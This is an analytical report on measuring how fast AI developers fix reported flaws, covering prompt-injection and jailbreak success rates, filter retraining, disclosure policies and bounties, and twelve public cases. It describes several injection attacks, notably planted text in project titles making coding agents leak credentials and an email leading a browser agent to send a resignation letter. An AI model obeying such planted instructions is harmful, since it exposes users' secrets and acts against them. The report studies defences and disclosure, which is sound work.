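Suppose a researcher reports a prompt injection that works against an AI assistant in 80% of attempts. On day 5 the developer ships a change that cuts this to 20%, and records a patch latency of five days. If 1,000 assistants read a page containing the injection, the attacker now hijacks about 200 of them instead of 800. Users are better off getting this improvement on day 5 than waiting for a complete fix.

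A fix that lowers an attack's success rate to 20% does much less to stop an attacker who can keep trying against the same person. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. The fix also does very little to stop anyone willing to reword the attack if a reworded version still works 60% of the time.

The researcher who reported the flaw may not notice any of this. If an attack still works 20% of the time, five attempts will all fail about a third of the time, so someone who tests the fix five times could easily conclude that it works.

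In practice, attempts aren't independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security firm Gray Swan in which a single strong attack got past Anthropic's Opus 4.5 model 4.7% of the time. At least one attempt succeeded 33.6% of the time in ten tries and 63% of the time in a hundred. If attempts were independent, those figures would have been 38% and 99%. Presumably attacks succeed easily in some of the test's scenarios and almost never in others. A developer therefore can't calculate a persistent attacker's success rate from the single-attempt rate and has to measure it.

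### Where to stop the clock

The invented case could continue like this:

| Day | What the developer has done | End point reached |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Cut the reported attack's success from 80% to 20% | None, only an improvement |
| 12 | Blocked the reported attack completely | Reported example blocked |
| 45 | Retrained the model so that all known variants succeed less than 2% of the time | Class of attacks below a stated rate |
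| 120 | Stopped the assistant sending files to a new address unless the user agrees | Successful attack does little harm |

The patch latency is 12, 45 or 120 days depending on the end point, and a developer that counts any improvement can claim 5.

Blocking the reported example is quick and easy to verify, but it may not stop a slightly different attack. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) trained a filter on one successful example of each of six types of jailbreak. Attacks of the same types, including altered versions, still succeeded 12% of the time on average. When they also trained the filter on about 1,000 imitations of each type, written by another language model, the success rate fell to about 1.3%.

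Reducing the success rate of a whole class of attacks below a stated level is closer to what users need, but the rate depends heavily on the test, so a developer could truthfully report very different figures for the same model. VentureBeat reported in early 2026 that a prompt injection against Anthropic's Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate rose to 78.6% without extra safeguards and 57.1% with them.

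Attack success rates can also reach zero on a demanding test. Anthropic's Opus 5, from July 2026, resisted prompt injection in all 129 scenarios of a browser test, according to The Decoder. If those were 129 independent trials, the result would still be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%. On a more general Gray Swan test, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8. A strict threshold therefore seems reasonable for new models, but the developer has to say which test it used.

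A stated rate also needs a limit on false alarms, since a model that refuses everything is immune to jailbreaks. The Chinese security company Sangfor sells a filter that screens messages to and from other companies' models. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* that an early version caught 97% of one type of jailbreak but also blocked 67% of harmless messages in the same style. The repaired version caught slightly more attacks and blocked under 2% of the harmless messages. Judged by attack success alone, the early version would have seemed to need almost no repair.

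At the last end point, some attacks still succeed, but the developer limits what they can do. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an AI agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will lie to the worker, so the company caps the refunds. ChatGPT has a similar control that detects when the assistant is about to send information it learned in the conversation to a third party. The control then either shows the user what would be sent and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer.

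This seems like the best end point for prompt injection, but it produces odd latencies. The model may be as easy to fool as before, so the flaw is still open by the second measure but closed by the third. One redesign can also close many reports on the same day, some a week old and others a year old. A redesign works only for the harms the designers thought of, and only if users read the confirmation before they click.

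Developers have fewer ways to redesign a system against jailbreaks, because the output itself is often the whole harm. A confirmation box doesn't help when the user asked for the harmful instructions. A developer can withhold the model from people it doesn't trust or keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data, but both measures also affect legitimate users.

### How quickly can a developer reduce a whole class of attacks?

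Peng and colleagues proposed in 2024 that developers should get good at responding to new jailbreaks rather than look for a perfect defence. Researchers had publicly broken even some of the best defences within hours of release. Under the proposal, developers would watch for new jailbreaks, generate many imitations of each one and train a filter on them. Given one example of each type of jailbreak, the best filter cut the success rate of further attacks of the same type by a factor of more than 240, and that of altered versions not used in its training by a factor of more than 15. Those factors would reduce a 48% success rate, for instance, to 0.2% and 3.2%. The filter refused only slightly more harmless requests than before.

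The experiment used six known attack types against three models of the time, and none of the attackers adapted to the filter. Peng and colleagues also warned that rapid response is a poor defence where a single harmful answer could do great damage. It works best when an attacker needs many exchanges, which gives the developer time to notice the attack.

Sangfor has since used a similar approach on live traffic. Since April 2026, its system has generated training data for each new threat and retrained the filter mostly without human help. Ming and colleagues report that this takes 16 hours, or 24 when the filter needs a second stage of training, compared with 40 to 90 hours by hand. In two months the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. The exception was an attack in a language that the models writing the training data handle poorly, and staff took over after the system failed twice.

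These times are much shorter than the 61-day average for Project Zero's reports, but they cover less of the response. The 16 hours consist of two for staff to confirm the threat and prepare examples, five to generate data, three to check it and six to train. They leave out the time before anyone noticed the threat and, apparently, the final release review. A filter is also quicker to retrain than the model behind it.

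Unusually, Sangfor has a written rule for when a fix is good enough. The new filter must score at least 95 out of 100 on the new threat and must not lose more than five points on any earlier one. The score is F1, which combines missed attacks and false alarms:

F1 = 100 × 2*C* / (2*C* + *M* + *A*)

Here *C* is the number of attacks caught, *M* the number missed and *A* the number of harmless messages blocked. A filter tested on 100 attacks and 100 harmless messages scores 95 if it misses five attacks and blocks five harmless messages. It also passes if it misses nine attacks and blocks no harmless messages, so a threat can count as closed while 9% of attacks get through. The score also depends on the test set. On one type of jailbreak, the final filter scored 97.0 on examples from Sangfor's own traffic but 92.4, a failing score, on a version that the researchers reproduced from an academic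 paper.

A fix of this kind can also stop working over time. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) found that a jailbreak detector eventually becomes ineffective if it isn't updated, because attackers change their methods, although they do so fairly slowly. In the invented case, attackers might replace variants that succeeded less than 2% of the time on day 45 with new ones that succeed 30% of the time a year later, even though the developer hasn't changed the product. There doesn't seem to be agreement on whether that is a new flaw or the old one reopened, and the latency figure depends on which it is.

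Developers don't always publish enough to calculate any latency. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how an automated attacker trained by OpenAI found a new class of attacks on the company's browser agent. In one demonstration, a malicious email led the agent to send the user's boss a resignation letter. OpenAI responded by releasing a retrained model with stronger safeguards. This looks like good practice, and OpenAI found the problem itself, but it didn't publish the date of discovery or the attacks' success rates before and after the update.

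### Which AI flaws do vendors accept?

A flaw has a patch latency only if the vendor agrees that it needs fixing. Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined this in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* for 264 AI vendors from the market research firm Gartner's lists in nine product categories. They looked for each vendor's disclosure policy on its website, on bug bounty platforms and through search engines, and found no reporting channel for 96 vendors (36%). Among companies that provide models, only 8% lacked a channel.

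Only 48 vendors, or 18%, mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Piao and colleagues split what those vendors wrote into 422 passages and sorted them by theme. Two researchers independently coded 100 passages and agreed closely (a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). One of them then coded the rest. The counts below show how often policies put some of the main kinds of flaw in or out of scope.

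| Kind of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data without permission | 9 | 0 |
| Bypassing authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false statements presented as fact) | 1 | 6 |

Vendors readily accept flaws they can describe in traditional security terms, such as a stranger reading a customer's data. They also accept model extraction, where the vendor is the victim. They are much less willing to accept flaws in what the model says. The numbers are small, so the difference between 9 and 10 is not meaningful, but the split between data access and jailbreaking is clear.

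The excluded flaws are common. Piao and colleagues found that discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the publicly reported incidents involving vendors in their sample, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports of such problems. News coverage probably exaggerates the gap, because journalists are more likely to cover an offensive chatbot than a data leak.

A vendor may fix AI flaws even if its policy doesn't mention them. The policy for Cursor, a coding tool, did not mention AI flaws, but the company had patched a prompt injection that let an attacker run code. Policies that mentioned AI were more likely to give a timetable for responding to reports (65%, against 31% of the others), so a study of response times that relies on published targets would mostly cover vendors that take AI reports seriously.

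### OpenAI's bounties from 2023 to 2026

OpenAI's bounties show how a developer's idea of a reportable flaw can change. In April 2023, OpenAI launched a bug bounty with rewards from $200 to $20,000 (OpenAI, 2023). It excluded issues with the content of model prompts and responses unless they had a directly verifiable effect on security. TechTarget's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program with Bugcrowd* quotes OpenAI's explanation that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". OpenAI asked people to report these issues through a separate form so that its researchers could use the reports to improve the model.

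In 2025 OpenAI made a narrow exception. Its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) invited researchers in July to find a universal jailbreak, a single prompt that would make ChatGPT's agent answer ten questions about biological and chemical dangers. *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) followed in August, offering $25,000 for the first complete success. Jailbreaks generally have no clear boundary, but these contests set one by requiring a prompt to get all ten answers.

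The larger change came in March, when OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty. It pays for prompt injections that reliably hijack an agent into doing something harmful or leaking a user's sensitive information. It also covers some harmful actions by agents that involve no traditional security flaw. Jailbreaks remain out of scope, except in the private contests. OpenAI will consider other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps", which is close to the test it used in 2023.

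To qualify for the bounty, a prompt injection must work at least 50% of the time. This is understandable, because staff waste a lot of time on reports they can't reproduce. But in the invented case, the change on day 5 would cut the attack's success rate from 80% to 20%. A second researcher who found it on day 6 couldn't claim a reward, though it would still hijack the assistant in one in five attempts. Asking for a reliable measurement, such as 20 successes in 100 recorded attempts, would solve the reproduction problem without excluding partly fixed flaws.

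In July OpenAI (2026) made the biology contest an ongoing private programme and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. Participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement. There are good reasons not to publish a working biology jailbreak, but the secrecy means outsiders can't see how quickly OpenAI blocks the ones it pays for. These are some of the reports where speed matters most.

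### When the flaw belongs to the feature

Vendors that close behavioural reports as intended behaviour have a serious argument. An assistant that acts on email has to let the email influence what it does, and attackers exploit that influence. OpenAI compares spotting a well-made prompt injection to spotting a lie, often without the context needed to check it. In December 2025 it wrote that prompt injection, like scams on the web, is unlikely ever to be fully "solved". If a remedy will take years of research, giving a report a 90-day deadline won't produce it any sooner.

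Google adds that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible. A vendor may also deny that a particular jailbreak did harm. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic did so when the outputs contained only public information.

Among the reasons Piao and colleagues collected, only two vendors said that patching these flaws was impossible. Eight said that the reports showed too little impact, seven that the behaviour was expected, five that it was hard to reproduce and four that the risk was low. Most of these reasons are judgements about how much the flaw matters, and vendors have an interest in judging that it matters little.

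Piao and colleagues reply that such policies amount to an admission that vendors ship products they can never fix, or at least not directly. They see a repeat of the software industry's old habit, which the security engineer Ross Anderson summed up as "ship it Tuesday and get it right by version three". Fortune (2025) carried a similar objection to browser agents, which let web content shape their behaviour, whereas ordinary browsers treat the web as untrusted. On this view, the vendor chose to give the agent access to a user's inbox, so it can't treat the resulting risk as unavoidable. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, told TechTarget in 2023 that the public should hear about the issues OpenAI chooses not to fix.

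The argument about the user's own session is the weakest part of the vendors' case. It works when someone tricks a chatbot into swearing, but not when the chatbot helps with a biological weapon, because the victims are other people. OpenAI's $50,000 reward suggests that the company agrees.

A developer can accept a report without promising a date for a complete fix, which vendors rightly say they can't give. Longpre and colleagues built their reporting system on this principle, accepting every kind of flaw and sorting the reports afterwards. The developer could then publish the attack's success rate for each new model, which would show whether the research it promised is making progress. A developer that closes a report as intended behaviour but halves the success rate of that whole class of attacks in its next model has done more for users than one that blocks a single prompt overnight.

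Outsiders can make that comparison only if developers publish comparable rates, and most don't. In mid-2026 VentureBeat compared what four developers had published about prompt injection. Anthropic gave success rates for four kinds of use, including results for repeated attempts. OpenAI gave a single score for one kind of use, based on known attacks. Meta gave one benchmark of agent tasks. Google had published no success rates for prompt injection.

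## How have AI developers handled flaws that outsiders reported?

AI developers have fixed some serious flaws quickly after outsiders reported them, but they have been worse at replying to reporters and telling users. In the public cases from 2025 and 2026 with usable dates, a full or partial fix took between 14 hours and about seven weeks. These times are shorter than the 61-day average for Project Zero's reports, but the cases are almost certainly not a fair sample.

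### Twelve public cases

Most of what outsiders know comes from the people who found the flaws. *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (Guan, 2026) describes one attack that worked on three companies' coding agents, and BestHub's *Prompt Injection Threat* gives the dates. A researcher known as requilence (2025) describes a dispute with OpenAI, as does Uzonyi (2026) in *Cross-Tenant Context Isolation Failure in ChatGPT*. Oasis Security's *Claudy Day* covers three flaws in Anthropic's Claude.ai, and ClawdBytes (2026), an obscure website, carries a one-sided complaint about Anthropic's silence.

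News coverage fills some of the gaps. The Hacker News, a security news site, briefly summarizes four more reports about OpenAI. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* adds the companies' replies to Guan and links to a story about the Model Context Protocol, Anthropic's standard for connecting AI systems to outside tools. A dash in the table means these accounts don't give the information.

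| Product and flaw | Reported | First human reply | Fixed | Advisory or CVE | Account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI transcription model: text resembling other users' answers | 29 May 2025 | 16 July 2025 | By 16 July 2025 | – | requilence |
| Claude Code Security Review: planted text exposes credentials | 17 October 2025 | – | 25 November 2025, in part | No | Guan |
| Google's Gemini CLI Action: same attack | 29 October 2025 | – | – | No | Guan |
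| ChatGPT: seven flaws exposing personal data | – | – | Some by 5 November 2025 | – | The Hacker News |
| GitHub Copilot Agent: same attack as on Claude Code | 8 February 2026 | – | 4 March 2026, doubtful | No | Guan |
| ChatGPT: hidden leak of conversations | – | – | 20 February 2026 | – | The Hacker News |
| Claude: context passing between models | Mid-February 2026 | 27 February 2026 | – | – | ClawdBytes |
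| Model Context Protocol: unsafe design | – | – | Declined, April 2026 | – | SecurityWeek |
| Claude.ai: three linked flaws | – | – | One of three by publication | – | Oasis Security |
| ChatGPT Workspace Agents: a link creates a rogue agent | – | – | By 8 June 2026 | – | The Hacker News |
| ChatGPT: possible leak between users | – | – | By July 2026 | – | Uzonyi |
| OpenAI login system: takeover of staff accounts | July 2026 | – | About 14 hours after the report | No public description by 19 September | The Hacker News |

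Only four of the twelve cases have dates for both the report and some kind of fix. Two of OpenAI's fixes have an exact or latest possible date but no report date. The security firm Check Point, which found the hidden leak of conversations, published 38 days after OpenAI fixed it. Zenity, which found the Workspace Agents flaw, published 46 days after the date by which OpenAI had dealt with it. Both reporters therefore waited more than a month afterwards to publish, but it's unclear how long users were exposed before the fix.

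The security firm Tenable reported seven flaws in ChatGPT, and OpenAI had fixed only some of them when Tenable published its findings. Counting the whole report as either fixed or unfixed would be misleading.

The date of the first human reply is available for only two cases, and both dates come from people complaining about slow replies. Reporters presumably have little reason to publish the date of a prompt reply. For example, CBS News' *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT* says that OpenAI responded promptly in the July case but doesn't give a time.

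### Fourteen hours

The fastest fix in the table followed a report by Hacktron, a security company. In July 2026, three of its researchers used Anthropic's Claude to get into an internal OpenAI code repository in under 72 hours. *Researchers used Claude to hack OpenAI* (Bradbury, 2026) retells Hacktron's account. The researchers exploited a bug in Discourse, the software that runs OpenAI's public help forum. They then used a flaw in OpenAI's login system to open the accounts of people who had signed in to the forum. One was an OpenAI employee whose account on Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, was linked to the company's private code.

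The researchers proposed a harmless change to that code to prove they had gained access, then stopped. According to Hacktron, OpenAI confirmed a fix about 14 hours after the report.

OpenAI's fast response to Hacktron's report is impressive, but the report was unusually easy to take seriously because Hacktron had already reached OpenAI's private code. OpenAI could also repair its own login system without waiting for customers to install anything. The case is good evidence that OpenAI can move fast in an emergency, but much weaker evidence of how it handles reports that nobody recognises as emergencies.

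OpenAI also treated the reporters reasonably well. Testing the forum was outside the scope of its bug bounty, and the researchers had entered other people's accounts, but OpenAI still paid them $6,500 on 1 September. It specified that the money was for the flaw on its own side, not for "the actions against Discourse". The sum seems low for a route into a company's private code. Fortune (2023) reported that OpenAI had paid someone the same amount within days of opening the bounty in April 2023.

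OpenAI was less open with the public. Hacktron published its account of the login flaw on 13 September, and OpenAI had still not publicly described the flaw when The Hacker News covered the story six days later. Many people had signed in to the forum and might have wanted to know that the flaw had put their accounts at risk.

### One attack, three companies

Of the cases in the table, Guan's attack comes closest to a controlled comparison, because three companies received reports of much the same flaw within four months. The attack worked against AI agents that run on GitHub Actions, a service for automating work on software projects. An attacker planted instructions in ordinary project text, such as the title of a proposed code change. The agent followed them and posted the project's secret credentials where the attacker could collect them.

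Anthropic received its report on 17 October 2025. The company asked whether the attack could expose more sensitive credentials, and after Guan showed that it could, raised the severity score from 9.3 to 9.4 out of 10. On 25 November, 39 days after the report, Anthropic blocked one command that the attack relied on and added a warning to the documentation. It paid $100 for the report.

Guan argues that this barely counts as a fix, because another common command would give an attacker the same information. According to SecurityWeek, Guan did not try a full bypass afterwards, so the argument is plausible but untested. Anthropic replied that the agent "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection", and its documentation now advises using the agent only on trusted changes. That restriction is awkward for a tool that checks proposed code for security problems, because changes from strangers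 most need checking.

The $100 reward for a flaw scored 9.4 was probably based on the category of the report, so it is weak evidence of how seriously Anthropic's security team took the report. The bounty terms that Anthropic published in May 2026 set a $100 reward for reports that lead to a security warning in the documentation. They also treat flaws in its GitHub Actions tools as "non-core" unless they affect something more important. Those terms are newer than the payment, but Anthropic was probably already using similar rates.

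Google paid $1,337 on 20 January 2026, 83 days after the report. It added instructions telling the model to be more careful but left the agent with the same tools, so a successful injection could still do the same damage. The date of that change isn't public, and the payment date isn't a sound substitute because a company can pay long before or after it fixes a flaw.

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, at first closed the report it received, saying that the behaviour was a known issue that did not present a significant risk and that it couldn't reproduce the problem. Guan then took apart the product's code and showed that GitHub had built a filter to prevent this kind of leak. GitHub reopened the report and paid $500 on 4 March, 24 days after receiving it.

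GitHub had the shortest recorded response time of the three, at 24 days. BestHub lists a fix on 4 March, but in the closing message that Guan quotes, GitHub called the problem an architectural limitation and said it was still "exploring ways to further restrict this". The 24 days may therefore measure how long GitHub took to close the report rather than to fix the flaw. Ranking the companies by latency would put GitHub first and Anthropic second and leave out Google, but it would not show which had done most to protect users.

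### Why did nobody publish an advisory?

None of the three companies issued an advisory or a CVE for Guan's findings. Lyons (2026) asked all three about it for *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds*, an article in the technology news site The Register, and none replied. Guan told Lyons that some users were "pinned to a vulnerable version", meaning they had set their projects to keep using an older release. Security scanners look for known CVEs, so they wouldn't warn those users about flaws that don't have one.

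The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* partly excuses the companies because there is no established framework for disclosing flaws in AI agents. A CVE entry normally lists the affected versions and a version that fixes the problem, but there may be no version that fixes a prompt injection.

This excuse isn't very convincing, because vendors have issued CVEs in other cases. Willison's *The Summer of Johann* notes that in August 2025 a flaw in GitHub Copilot that let planted text run code on a user's machine had its own CVE. The Next Web itself mentions three CVEs for a tool that Anthropic built on the Model Context Protocol. A CVE entry could also have said that the risk remained and that users should restrict the agent's access, roughly as Anthropic did in its documentation.

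Under its written policy, OpenAI generally assigns CVEs to exploitable, important flaws in software it distributes, and generally does not assign them to flaws on its own servers (OpenAI, 2025). Under a similar rule, Anthropic's agent would have been a natural candidate for a CVE, since customers run it in their own projects. Flaws that OpenAI fixes in ChatGPT would usually not get one. This has a practical justification, since users have nothing to install, but it means that the public catalogue will omit most of the flaws in OpenAI's best-known product.

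A developer can also decide that there is nothing to fix. In April 2026 Anthropic declined to change a feature of the Model Context Protocol that SecurityWeek described as a "by design" flaw with the potential for widespread supply-chain attacks. Such attacks reach many organisations through software they share. Caution is reasonable, because changing the protocol's design could break products that other companies have built on it. But leaving the design unchanged means that each of those companies has to deal with the risk separately.

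### Two disputes over leaked conversations

When a user reports that a language model has shown them what looks like somebody else's private data, the report is unusually hard to judge because the system may have leaked the data or the model may have made it up. OpenAI has had at least one dispute over such a report in each of the last two years.

On 29 May 2025 requilence sent OpenAI an encrypted email about a speech-to-text model. When given long recordings, the model had returned fluent passages in several languages, unrelated to the audio. One was a detailed financial analysis of an obscure company in Kazakhstan. ChatGPT couldn't supply the company's figures without searching the web, which suggested to requilence that the passage had come from another user's session.

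OpenAI initially sent requilence only an automatic acknowledgement of the report. After a follow-up on 10 June also went unanswered, requilence published a warning without technical details on 15 July, citing the 45-day disclosure norm that CERT/CC uses. OpenAI's security team replied the next morning.

OpenAI said that recordings near the 1,500-second limit had been reaching the model as an empty query. A model with no input continues from a random starting point, and the result can be coherent. The company added that a fix was already live. requilence then checked the financial analysis, found that its figures were suspiciously round and didn't match public filings, and apologised for calling it a leak.

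OpenAI was right about the flaw but handled the report badly. It conceded in a public reply on the discussion forum Hacker News that it "took a while to respond". A short explanation in June would probably have prevented a false public alarm. OpenAI's engineers had evidently dealt with the bug, though they may have found it without requilence's help. If so, the 48 days between the report and the reply don't measure OpenAI's response to that report.

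In a 2026 dispute, Uzonyi reported through Bugcrowd, the company that runs OpenAI's bounty, that ChatGPT had answered an ordinary request with another person's medical information. A reviewer closed the report as not reproducible and asked for proof of impact. Uzonyi insisted in a follow-up that the data were real, but it was marked as a duplicate. Uzonyi then filed a third report with "URGENT" in the title.

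OpenAI later reopened the case after a broader internal review confirmed an underlying technical problem, which the company said "occurred only in narrow conditions". It fixed the problem, rated the report P1 (Bugcrowd's top priority), and paid $2,000.

Uzonyi and OpenAI still disagree about what Uzonyi saw. Uzonyi's summary says OpenAI confirmed that the data belonged to another user, but further down, the same document says OpenAI confirmed neither this nor that the output contained personal information at all. OpenAI acknowledged only unexpected output that "appeared to contain potentially sensitive information" unrelated to the conversation. The flaw's top rating makes it less likely that the model simply made up the data, but it doesn't prove a breach, because OpenAI may have rated the flaw by what it could have exposed.

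Uzonyi reasonably concludes that trying to reproduce the output can't show whether the original text was real, since a genuine leak may depend on rare conditions and a model can invent convincing records at any time. Only the developer can compare the text with its own logs, so Uzonyi proposes that nobody should close such a report as irreproducible until someone with access to the logs has checked the text against them.

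The objection to checking these reports is the effort it takes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer receives 200 reports of this kind and only four are real leaks. A reviewer who rejects all 200 will be right 98% of the time but will miss every leak. Checking them all means 196 wasted searches through private records, which also intrudes on privacy. Checking still seems worthwhile for reports that contain specific names, dates or files, because these are quick to look up and a real leak could be very serious.

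OpenAI's handling of these two reports doesn't easily fit a general reputation for either speed or slowness. Fortune reported that in April 2023 its bounty programme was accepting or rejecting reports in two hours on average. That figure covered only the programme's first days and 14 accepted flaws, and it would not have included a report emailed to a different address. A fast decision also isn't necessarily a good one, as Uzonyi's first rejection shows.

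### Terms for reporters, and terms for everyone else

requilence avoided the bounty programme because of its terms, which seemed to forbid any public discussion of a flaw even after a fix. One commenter in requilence's discussion thread replied that such terms are "pretty standard for bounty programs" and that anyone who dislikes them can publish independently. That is true, but a researcher who does so gives up the reward and may lose some legal protection.

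After OpenAI had fixed the flaw Uzonyi reported and paid him, it told him that its analysis was still under way. Under the restriction, until OpenAI approved more, he could say only that he had submitted a report and received an award. A fuller account has since appeared on Bugcrowd, marked as disclosed, but at the time he had no date for when the restriction would end. He asks for people who report serious privacy flaws to get one.

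Anthropic's terms are friendlier in tone but similar in effect. The company says it fully supports researchers' right to publish, but it asks them not to reveal even that a flaw exists until they have its written confirmation, and it sets no deadline for giving it.

Both companies are more specific about acknowledging reports than about fixing flaws.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledges a report | Within three business days | Aims for three business days |
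| Fixes a flaw | Promptly, where feasible; no date | No date |
| Lets the reporter publish | After written confirmation | After a fix or adequate mitigation, on an agreed timetable |
| Publishes flaws in other people's software | After 90 days; from 2027, after 30 or 45 | Usually with consent; no fixed deadline |

Three business days is within the norm CISA suggests, so neither company's promise is unusual. OpenAI published its target in November 2025, four months after the dispute with requilence. An automatic email could meet either promise. requilence got one on the day of the report, then waited 48 days for a person to reply.

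The complaint on ClawdBytes accuses Anthropic of breaking its promise. According to the site, the first human reply came about four business days late and classified the report as "feedback and thoughtful suggestions". A second message, 16 minutes later, forwarded the report to a security team, but the reporter received no substantive reply in the 94 days the complaint covers. The reporter also never received a reply from the address that Anthropic gives for model safety problems.

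That account includes no reply from Anthropic, and it isn't clear that the company's three-day commitment applied. The commitment appears in the terms of a bounty for flaws in Anthropic's infrastructure and code. Those terms exclude problems with model behaviour and send them, with no promised reply time, to the address where the complainant reportedly got no answer. If the complaint is accurate, Anthropic may have kept to its terms while ignoring someone for three months. Reports about model behaviour, which are closest to what people usually mean by AI safety, would then have the weakest guarantee of an answer.

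The larger imbalance is over deadlines. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* allows other vendors a 14-day extension if they are making progress, but it does not generally cover reports that Anthropic receives. If the 2027 rules had applied to Guan's report, Anthropic would have had 30 days to fix a critical flaw. It took 39 days to produce a partial fix, so it would have needed the extension.

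Like OpenAI, Anthropic wants reports to be "unconditional", and it offers legal protection only for those that are. This might exclude researchers who announce a publication date, as Anthropic does when it reports flaws to other vendors. Anthropic probably intends the clause to stop extortion, and it could easily state that purpose.

A company can reasonably defend treating the two roles differently. Publishing an unfixed flaw in Claude or ChatGPT could expose an enormous number of people at once, and a bounty is a voluntary contract under which the company pays for some control over timing. But these arguments only concern publication, and don't explain why a company that expects volunteers to repair serious flaws in 30 days won't set itself a target for repairing its own.

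In Anthropic's terms, the closest thing to a target for fixing flaws quickly concerns other people's software. The company won't normally pay for a report that it is running software with a widely publicised flaw until a patch has been available for 30 days, though elsewhere the same terms mention seven days. In effect, Anthropic gives itself up to a month to install the patch.

OpenAI is more consistent, since it neither promises nor demands a fixed date. However, it encouraged researchers to use its bug bounty program in its public reply to requilence, yet it generally declines to join other companies' programs when it reports flaws to them. It doesn't give a reason, but one advantage is that it avoids confidentiality terms like its own.

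Google comes closest to accepting the deadline it sets for others, because Project Zero applies the same rules when it finds flaws in Google's products. Arghire (2026), in *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline*, reports that the team will allow 60 days from February 2027 and 30 days from January 2028. Google took 44 days on average to fix the flaws in Schoen's data, so it will have to work faster to meet the 30-day deadline, or its own team will publish flaws before they are fixed. These deadlines apply only to flaws that Project Zero finds, so an outsider who reports a flaw in Gemini doesn't get the same guarantee.

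### Why the table can't rank developers

Six of the twelve cases involve OpenAI, four Anthropic, one Google and one GitHub. This distribution probably reflects which products researchers choose to attack and which stories journalists choose to cover. Google and Microsoft had other flaws in the period. The Next Web mentions attacks on Gemini through calendar invitations and on Microsoft's Copilot in January 2026, but doesn't report how either company responded. Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers don't appear in the table, but that isn't evidence that they have fewer flaws or handle reports better.

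Public cases are also a tiny part of a developer's security work. In November 2026 Anthropic said it had fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). Many of these may have been trivial, and the figure doesn't show how many outsiders reported. Even so, four public cases are weak evidence of how quickly a company with that many issues typically fixes them.

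The bigger problem is that how a developer handles a case affects whether it becomes public. Reporters have a grievance to air if they are ignored, but little to write about if they get a quick reply, a fix and a fair reward, unless the attack was spectacular, like Hacktron's. Security firms have a further reason to publicise dramatic flaws, because they sell protection against them.

Selective publicity can badly distort a comparison between developers. As a hypothetical example, suppose that two developers each receive 1,000 reports, and that the better one mishandles 100 and the worse one 200. If reporters publicise 20% of the mishandled cases and 1% of the others, the better developer will have 29 public cases, of which 20 look bad, and the worse one will have 48, of which 40 look bad. Outsiders would rank the two correctly but think that both mishandle most reports.

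Now suppose the worse developer's bounty terms keep more people quiet, so that only 5% of its mishandled cases become public. It then has 18 public cases, of which 10 look bad. Its rival has more public cases that look bad, and they make up a larger share of its total (69% against 56%), even though the worse developer mishandles twice as many reports. Any ranking based on public cases would place the worse developer higher because of its confidentiality terms.

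Individual cases, even unusual ones, still show how particular companies have acted. Three large companies paid for reports of a serious flaw and published no advisory. In two cases about a year apart, OpenAI fixed a flaw in 14 hours and left a reporter waiting 48 days for a human reply, so a single number for its response speed would hide a lot of variation.

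## How can response times mislead, by accident or by design?

A developer's average response time usually covers only the flaws it has fixed, so it leaves out the reports the developer has neglected longest. Comparing developers can also mislead, because they receive different kinds of reports about different kinds of products. And a developer can improve its figures without fixing anything sooner.

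A hypothetical example shows how large these effects can be. A developer receives 100 valid reports, fixes 60 of the flaws on day 10 and another 20 on day 60. The other 20 are still open on day 180, when an outsider collects the data.

### The reports an average leaves out

The mean for the 80 fixed flaws is (60 × 10 + 20 × 60) / 80 = 22.5 days. A developer would naturally publish this figure, and the arithmetic is correct, but it leaves out the 20 open reports, which have already waited 180 days each. Treating them as fixed on the day of the count gives a mean of (600 + 1,200 + 3,600) / 100 = 54 days. The true mean must be higher, but nobody can know yet by how much. If each of the 20 takes 365 days to fix, the mean will be 91 days.

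Reports still open after 180 days are censored, meaning an outsider knows only that their final latency exceeds 180 days. Tenable excluded never-fixed flaws from an analysis of how long vulnerabilities last inside organisations, explaining that they "can skew the overall results". But excluding them also skews the results, because the flaws that are hardest to fix, or that organisations least want to fix, are the most likely to remain open.

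Cyentia, a security research firm, demonstrates the problem with 1,000 real observations of vulnerabilities on organisations' computers, 250 of them still open. The mean is 70 days for the closed cases and 108 days when the open ones count at their current age. (This is the time organisations took to deal with flaws on their own machines, not the time vendors took to write patches, but the arithmetic is the same.)

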